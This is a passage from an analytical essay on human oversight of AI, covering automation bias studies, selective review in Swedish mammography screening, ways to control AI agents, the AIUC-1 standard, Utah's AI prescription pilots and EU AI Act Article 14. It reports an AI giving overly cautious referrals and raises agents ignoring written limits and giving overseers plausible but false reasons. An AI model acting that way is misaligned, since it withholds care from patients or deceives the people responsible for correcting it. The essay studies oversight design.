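Defenders of human review can reply that many of these failures come from bad working conditions. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), reviewers need time, expertise, evidence, authority and protection by their organization to judge independently. The paper calls review without these "fictional human oversight". At Cigna, for example, doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds per claim, so their results show very little about what doctors could catch in ten minutes.

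Reviewers need time to catch errors, but the physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and still scored lower with flawed advice. Researchers have directly tested some other conditions for effective review.

One safeguard is to have reviewers decide before they see the AI's output. An experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, cited in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), found that this reduces overreliance, but that people prefer systems that don't require it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study all answered first, yet they still abandoned correct answers when a citation looked convincing. They also kept many wrong answers, rejecting CORA's correct answer in 36 percent of the cases where it could have corrected them. Deciding first may therefore help reviewers catch more of the AI's errors but lead them to reject more of its correct outputs. It also takes longer, because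 the reviewer has to do the whole task before seeing the AI's answer.

*Training.* The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training. Green cites earlier research showing that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it, so making overseers aware of it, as Article 14 of the EU AI Act envisages, is unlikely to be enough. Training may work better if it covers the specific mistakes a system makes. For example, a radiologist who knows that a tool often mistakes scars for tumors can check for that error.

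**Warnings about particular outputs.** *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians trained in using AI diagnosed six cases with help from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers deliberately put errors in three of its recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, yellow or green light for each recommendation. The researchers chose each color by averaging accuracy ratings from three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others.

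This result is promising because a clinic could show such a light on every recommendation at little cost. But the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure. Other models may also be better at detecting errors that researchers inserted than errors that ChatGPT made itself, particularly if all the models learned the same falsehood in training. A green light on a wrong recommendation could make the physician more likely to accept it.

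The evidence on whether explanations of the AI's output help people is mixed. In their 2024 study, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people an explanation. Their 2026 analysis found that AI improved people's performance more when it gave an explanation, although this may reflect other differences between the experiments. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the recommendations didn't eliminate the problem.

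The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study complained that they never learned whether their decisions, or the AI's, had been right. The full report on the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and biases, along with guidelines on when to override the AI.

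Feedback is harder to provide for some decisions than for others. A radiologist can learn from a later biopsy whether a suspicious spot was cancer, but a recruiter never finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed. An insurer that refuses surgery may not learn that the patient needed it unless someone appeals. When the outcome is unknown, organizations can test reviewers on old files on which several experts agree and tell them which ones they got wrong.

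### Selective review and the Swedish mammography trial

Choosing which outputs to review may help more than improving the reviewer. Suppose the reviewer from the start of this section checks an AI that makes 20 errors in 1,000 outputs. Reviewing every output would raise the number of errors to about 30. If the system flagged 100 doubtful outputs containing 12 of the 20 errors, and the reviewer checked only those, they would correct six errors and introduce about two. That would leave about 16 errors after a tenth of the work.

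The benefit depends on how well the system identifies its own doubtful outputs. In this example, eight errors are in outputs that nobody reads, so better reviewers wouldn't find them.

The best evidence that selective review can work comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) compared this system with one in which AI software sent each examination to either one radiologist or two and helped them detect suspicious areas. They randomly assigned 105,915 women between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

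Screening with AI found 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). The rest were *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed between screenings. Specificity, the share of women without cancer who got a correct negative result, was 98.5 percent in both groups, so AI did not increase false alarms. Radiologists also had less reading to do, with a 44 percent reduction in interim results (ecancer, January 2026).

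The trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not increase the number of interval cancers. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a difference that may be due to chance. Together with the detection figures, these rates imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but the AI group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the additional cancers may have been slow-growing and would have appeared later, and others might never have harmed the patient, so the higher detection rate probably overstates the medical benefit.

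In the trial, a second human reading of every mammogram found fewer cancers and took more work than AI-supported screening, although it sounds like a stricter safeguard. The trial doesn't show that AI can screen alone, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It also can't separate the benefit of directing radiologists' attention from the benefit of showing them suspicious areas.

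Other organizations may find this hard to copy. The Swedish researchers could follow the women until their next screening and learn which cancers the radiologists had missed. A law firm that lets software decide which contracts need a second lawyer may not discover a missed clause for years, so it would have to recheck a random sample of the contracts that only one lawyer read.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

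Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in which the AI system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. Both could ask questions and order tests before making a diagnosis. On very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the AI diagnosed 83 percent correctly, compared with 36 percent for physicians with access to reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 percent and 47 percent.

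In 100 difficult cases, the AI would be right in 83 and those physicians in only 36. If they reviewed the AI's diagnoses and always substituted their own, they would replace at least 47 correct diagnoses with wrong ones. A reviewer who overrode the AI less often could still do harm. For example, a reviewer who corrected five of the AI's 17 errors but changed six of its 83 correct diagnoses to wrong ones would leave one fewer patient correctly diagnosed.

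The study didn't measure how well physicians review the AI's answers, and they may be better at that than at making the diagnosis themselves. A physician who would never have thought of a rare disease may still notice that the AI's diagnosis of it doesn't fit a blood test result. Reviewers could therefore catch the AI's errors without being more accurate than it overall.

In a simulated case, the AI also receives reliable answers to its questions, while a real patient may forget to mention a medicine or be too embarrassed to describe a symptom. Physicians might therefore contribute more by examining the patient and checking the facts given to the AI than by second-guessing its conclusion. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of a task. This gives the idea some support, but it is only a correlation,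 and the researchers call for controlled experiments to test it.

If accuracy is the only aim, these results weaken the case for requiring a generalist to approve every AI diagnosis. A regulator could instead require a hospital to test whether its reviewers improve on the AI's results, and let it limit review to doubtful cases if they don't. The rule would have to require regular retesting, because a new version of the AI could shift the error rate enough to change whether review helps.

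This conclusion does not extend to every kind of AI output. An AI that diagnoses rare diseases well may be poor at predicting how long a particular patient needs rehabilitation. A reviewer who can't improve a diagnosis may still spot a fake citation in a legal brief within minutes. An insurer or regulator setting a review rule therefore needs evidence about the specific task the rule covers.

### Why accuracy doesn't settle the matter

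Some errors do much more harm than others. An insurer's software might recommend refusing 1,000 requests for treatment and be wrong about 30 of them. A reviewer who corrects half of all errors and wrongly changes 2 percent of correct outputs would prevent 15 wrongful refusals, but would also approve about 19 requests that the insurer should have refused. Review would increase the number of errors from 30 to about 34, but it would still be worthwhile if going without necessary treatment is, say, five times as bad as receiving treatment that the plan need not have covered. This supports the state laws that require a clinician to review refusals but not approvals.

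Review also protects rights that don't depend on the AI's average accuracy. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of a provider that designs hiring software to satisfy a statistical definition of fairness, such as equal selection rates for men and women. EU anti-discrimination law relies more on context and how judges assess the particular case. The person overseeing the software would have to consider that law even if the software met the provider's definition. Judging by the recruiters in the Joint Research Centre's study, few overseers would do this without clear instructions.

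People who lose a job or medical care may also want a hearing. An employee who reviews AI outputs without speaking to the people affected doesn't provide one, even if the employee catches many errors.

Accountability is an even weaker reason to review every output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that under the GDPR, the organization remains responsible even when an employee approves the system's proposals. A company can make an executive accountable for the system's results without requiring anyone to sign each decision. Unlike most reviewers, that executive may also have the power to replace the system.

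## What can be required when AI agents act without prior review?

An *AI agent* carries out actions, such as sending messages or making payments, rather than only producing text or advice. A busy agent takes far more actions than people can check. A rule requiring a person to approve every action would force the company to slow the agent down until it was hardly worth using, or to let reviewers approve actions they hadn't examined. Other safeguards let most actions go ahead unreviewed and are meant to limit any harm that results.

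### The workload of approving every action

Suppose an online retailer's agent answers customers, changes orders and issues refunds. It carries out 10,000 actions a day, and a reviewer needs two minutes to check each one:

10,000 actions × 2 minutes = 20,000 minutes = about 333 hours

333 hours ÷ 8 hours per shift = about 42 people

The retailer would need 42 reviewers on duty every day. It would need only about 10 if reviewers spent only 30 seconds on each action, but that is barely enough time to open the customer's order history.

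Approval also causes delays. If a complicated return takes 20 steps and each step waits 15 minutes for a reviewer, the customer waits five hours for something the software could finish in a minute.

Even careful reviewers could miss harm that results from many actions together. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles mail for the leader of a research group and declines low-priority requests. Each refusal to meet a student may look reasonable, but together the refusals can leave the student without supervision. A reviewer who sees one message at a time would probably approve them all. This argument is based on reasoning about how agents work, not on measurements of reviewers.

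### Alternatives to approving each action

The retailer could require approval only above a risk threshold, such as for refunds over €200. If 3 percent of actions qualify, reviewers have 300 to check each day, which takes 10 hours. But an agent could wrongly pay 1,000 refunds of €20, costing the retailer €20,000, and no reviewer would see any of them. A threshold also works only if the software classifies actions correctly. It can easily measure the size of a refund, but it may not recognize that a reply to an angry customer admits legal liability.

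Random sampling catches problems that a threshold misses, because any action can be selected. Checking 200 actions a day takes less than seven hours. If 1 percent of the agent's actions are wrong, the sample will contain about two errors a day, and the retailer will soon notice. Rare errors are much harder to find. An error that happens once a day has a 2 percent chance of being in that day's sample, so reviewers would take 50 days on average to find one, and by then about 50 customers would have been harmed.

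Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention. The retailer could cap refunds at €50 each and €5,000 a day, and give the agent no access to payroll. The payment system should enforce the caps, since an agent may misread or ignore a limit that exists only in its written instructions. Even with enforced caps, the agent could still waste up to €5,000 a day, and limits cover only the dangers that somebody thought of.

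A supervisor could also watch the agent and stop it when something goes wrong. An agent that takes 10,000 actions in 24 hours takes about seven a minute, so a supervisor who needs ten minutes to notice a fault lets about 70 actions through. An automatic kill switch reacts faster, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that someone must anticipate and specify the events that trigger it, which is often impossible when an agent works in unfamiliar situations. Under a draft requirement from HITRUST, which certifies organizations' information security, assessors would confirm that operators can evaluate a model's outputs and intervene. An assessor should also measure how many actions the agent completes before an intervention takes effect.

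Finally, the retailer could make some actions reversible, for example by holding refunds for 24 hours before paying them, or by keeping backups so it can restore deleted orders. Holding a refund gives people time to correct a mistake, but only if they find it within those 24 hours. Other actions can't be reversed, such as disclosing one customer's address to another.

These methods work better together because they fail in different ways. The retailer could cap what the agent spends, hold refunds for a day, require approval for the riskiest 3 percent of actions and review a sample of 200 others. This would take about 17 hours of review a day, the work of just over two people instead of 42. Actions that are both harmful and irreversible should still wait for approval, because none of the other methods can undo them.

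### AIUC-1 and insurance for agents

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) wrote AIUC-1, which the industry group Cloud Security Alliance describes as a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. AIUC also arranges insurance for agents, so the standard could give insurers a common way to assess the agents.

The control closest to human review is C007, which calls for a system that flags high-risk outputs for a person to review. In April 2026, *Flag high risk outputs*, a page in myctrl.tools' third-party catalog of such controls, listed C007 as optional, so a company could meet the standard at that time without one.

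The evidence for C007 also focuses more on detecting high-risk outputs than on reviewing them. The core evidence is a document that defines high-risk outputs, for instance by a threshold for financial advice, and proof that software detects them. Evidence of how people review the flagged outputs, such as who the reviewers are and how quickly they respond, is only supplemental. The control doesn't require the agent to wait for review. If the retailer's agent flagged a €5,000 refund and paid it at once, a person might not review it until the next morning.

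In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, obtained insurance for its agents based on AIUC-1 certification. An insurer may learn a good deal from the certificate about the agents' security and testing. But C007, which covers human review of the riskiest outputs, was optional that spring, so an insurer would have had to ask whether anyone reviewed them.

Critics see a conflict of interest in AIUC both writing the standard and arranging the insurance. A lenient standard would bring in more certified customers, each a potential buyer of insurance. The usual defense is that lenient standards lead to claims, which discourages leniency. That is persuasive if the company pays the claims, but a company that only arranges cover may earn its fee even when another insurer bears the loss. The defense therefore depends on how much of AIUC's own money is at risk.

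In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC recommended that skilled and "functionally independent" people review financial institutions' AI. It added that the rules need not prescribe any particular certification framework, so it wasn't asking regulators to make its own standard compulsory. Independent reviewers would make the certificates more trustworthy, but they would still assess agents against AIUC's requirements, and AIUC decides which of those are optional.

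### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah is testing a different approach, in which physicians review everything at first and then less as evidence accumulates. The state's AI office can temporarily waive rules so that companies can try out AI products. Its first agreement on prescriptions is with Doctronic, a health technology company whose AI renews existing ones.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows an AI to renew a patient's prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refer the patient to a physician. The patient first proves their identity and photographs the prescription label or pill bottle. The AI checks a prescription database for a more recent version, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and whether the treatment still works. Despite the agreement's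 title, the parties signed it in October 2025.

The contract combines most of the safeguards that the retailer could use. It limits the AI in advance to a list of about 190 drugs and bars it from starting new treatments, changing existing ones or renewing controlled substances. Complicated cases go to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any point. The state can end the agreement at any time. Only reversibility is weak, because a patient who stops taking a medicine can't undo the doses already taken.

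Utah has since approved a similar arrangement for new prescriptions. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla Health's AI began prescribing eight acne creams and gels in October 2026. Both companies' plans withdraw review in three phases:

| Physician's review | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|
| Every prescription, before it goes to the pharmacy | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
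| Every prescription, after the AI has issued it | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| A monthly sample | 5 to 10 percent | At least 10 percent |

Press reports describe Doctronic's phases differently from the contract. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives the first threshold as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, not 250 patients in total. The contract lists nine classes, which would mean 2,250 prescriptions. The difference matters for a class such as blood thinners, which only a few of the first 250 patients might take. *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, in Fierce Healthcare, reports that physicians will check only 10 percent of cases in the second phase, but the contract requires them to check every case.

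### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Utah can waive only its own rules. According to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but the Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

Under the contract, the state's licensing division also will not discipline a provider merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, as long as the provider has no direct contact with the patient or with other health care providers. A doctor can therefore keep their license even if they never saw the renewal, whereas a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note takes responsibility for its contents.

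The contract leaves patients' legal remedies intact, so they can still sue, but it doesn't require Doctronic to carry insurance. The company must have adequate financial resources and must protect the state's agencies against claims, though that protection helps officials and not patients.

Doctronic bought malpractice insurance anyway, and Becker's reports that the policy holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. Doctronic calls the policy the first of its kind, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. In the same article, Mello, the Stanford scholar who criticized health insurers' "toothless" reviewers, says courts haven't yet settled the question of liability, mostly because no one has brought it before them.

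Utah should have made this insurance compulsory. Compensation matters more when a physician no longer sees each renewal, and a patient can't check whether the company's policy covers the AI or has one of the broad AI exclusions described earlier. England's regulator of solicitors already requires Garfield.Law, which handles small debts rather than medicines, to carry minimum cover.

### Results so far

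Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic was still in the first phase seven months into the partnership, so a physician approved every prescription renewal. Headlines about AI renewing prescriptions without doctors described a plan that had not yet taken effect.

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second one looked at the case. At least one of the two approved the renewal in 97 percent of cases.

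Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would recommend renewing 720, the first physician would question about 65 of these, and both physicians would decline to approve about 22. Those 22 renewals would not necessarily harm anyone, since the physicians may only have wanted another blood test. But in the third phase the AI would send all 22 to the pharmacy, and a 10 percent sample would include about two of them.

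When the AI referred patients to a physician for clinical reasons, the physicians considered 31 percent of the referrals overly cautious. An overly cautious referral is much less dangerous than a wrong renewal, but a patient could run out of blood pressure tablets while waiting.

These figures come from a small sample, and the physicians work with Doctronic. They judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected, so if the AI never asked about a new symptom, they had no reason to object. The state has begun an independent review, which would be more informative if its physicians interviewed some of the patients.

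An earlier update, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers about the first three months of the program. Nobody had reported a serious safety incident, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its AI and its physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers who tried to manipulate the system found possible weaknesses, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence that the program benefits patients.

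The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. On April 20, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter calling for the program's immediate suspension. The state refused the next day, arguing that the pilot was safe because a physician still reviewed every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a reasonable defense of the first phase but not of the later ones, which were the board's main concern. HealthDay reported in November that the state had kept the program but removed two drugs from the list. Nolla met the board before its own approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee its reviews.

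### How much evidence justifies less review

In its letter to the board, Utah says that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before each new phase. The contract lists measures, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no minimum for any of them. The state could therefore let Doctronic advance with 91 percent agreement or insist on 99 percent.

The number of patients matters too. Suppose physicians reviewed 250 renewals for 250 different patients and found no serious errors. The AI might still make serious errors at a low rate and have been lucky. If its true rate were 1.2 percent, the chance of seeing none in 250 would be:

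0.988²⁵⁰ = about 5 percent

Even if physicians found no serious errors in the first phase, the true rate could therefore be as high as 1.2 percent of renewals, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, if the AI renewed 10,000 prescriptions a year, about 120 would contain a serious error. After 1,250 patients without a serious error, the upper limit would fall to 0.24 percent, or 24 a year. Both calculations assume that physicians recognize every serious error they see.

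The second phase therefore provides most of the evidence, but in that phase the pharmacy may fill a prescription before the physician reads it. This is a fair compromise for an allergy tablet. For a blood thinner, the state could keep requiring prior review until it had results for several hundred patients who take that drug.

Monthly samples are likely to miss rare errors. If the AI renewed 2,000 prescriptions in a month and two contained serious errors, a 10 percent sample would have an 81 percent chance of missing both, and a 5 percent sample would have a 90 percent chance. Reviewers would have to find most such errors through complaints, reports from pharmacists and targeted checks of the riskiest drugs.

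Evidence also becomes outdated when the AI changes. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that physicians found the system too cautious, so the company can tune it to approve more renewals. The tuned system might approve patients whom the earlier one referred to a physician, and the earlier results would provide little evidence about those patients. The contract does not require a changed system to return to the first phase. A better contract would require prior review of a new batch of renewals after any change that affects which patients the AI approves.

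Two other Utah pilots have a stronger safeguard against withdrawing review too soon. August AI will refill medicines for long-term conditions, and Expect Fitness will offer pelvic floor therapy. According to HealthDay, both need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight. A state official therefore has to look at the results and take responsibility for the decision.

Despite these gaps, Utah's approach is more sensible than requiring review forever or never requiring it. The retailer's 42 reviewers would spend most of their time confirming correct refunds, and people who rarely find errors tend to stop looking for them. A state that withdraws review in steps can learn from each step, if it decides in advance which results would make it restore review. Mello also warns that approval of one limited use soon leads to much wider ones. Utah approved renewals first, then psychiatric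 renewals by a company called Legion Health, then new prescriptions for acne, all before Doctronic was known to have left its first phase.

### Can an agent comply with Article 14?

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems, including agents. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but the retailer's refund agent isn't.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that such an agent can comply with Article 14. In their view, the article depends on an overseer who can understand in real time what the system is doing and can stop or reverse it. An agent may delegate tasks to other agents and work faster than anyone can follow, and even its developers have a limited understanding of how it reaches decisions.

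Gardhouse and colleagues also see a gap between the duties of providers and deployers. A provider may leave some oversight measures to the deployer, but in their view it is unclear whether the deployer's duty to follow the instructions for use requires it to set up complex oversight. A bank using AI in hiring could argue that appointing a trained recruiter was enough, even if the provider had recommended a daily check of rejected applicants.

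Baum and colleagues are more optimistic. They accept that nobody can usefully approve each of an agent's actions, but argue that people can exercise much of their control before the agent starts. The overseer writes what they call a *normative agenda*, which sets out the agent's rules, values and limits, and when it must hand a case to a person. The agent works within this agenda, and afterwards the overseer reads its logs and reasons and revises the agenda before the next round.

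For a recruitment agent, the agenda might forbid rejecting anyone because of a career break and require a recruiter's decision whenever the agent is unsure about a foreign degree. If the logs showed that the agent had rejected most applicants from one university, the recruiter could add a rule to address this.

Baum and colleagues match this arrangement to Article 14's list of abilities. Readable logs help the overseer monitor the agent, an agenda expressed as reasons helps them interpret its output, and the power to revise the agenda, together with built-in triggers and stops, lets them override or halt it. They don't match anything to the remaining ability, awareness of automation bias. This omission matters because the overseer relies partly on the agent's own account of its reasons. If the agent gives a plausible but false reason for rejecting someone, a trusting overseer will leave the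 agenda unchanged.

They acknowledge that agendas and inspection records could create an illusion of control if a company produces the documents but changes nothing. Part of their response is that the person who sets the agenda must answer for any harm within their role, even if they are not at fault. This is a moral duty to explain and justify, and it doesn't determine who pays compensation. Their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents, and excludes cases where an institution is in charge or several agents negotiate with each other. Most companies that use high-risk agents are institutions, so the account needs more work before a bank could rely on it.

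The two sides agree that real-time review of every action is unrealistic. They differ on whether control exercised beforehand is enough under a law that also calls for overseers to be able to reverse an output "in any particular situation". That probably depends on what the provider allows the agent to do. If a recruitment agent holds each rejection for three days and shows recruiters the reasons, they can still reverse any of them, and can use an agenda set in advance to choose which ones to read. If it emails rejections immediately and deletes the applications, recruiters cannot reverse them, whatever agenda was set. A provider can avoid the second design, so Article 14 may limit what high-risk agents can do alone rather than rule them out altogether.
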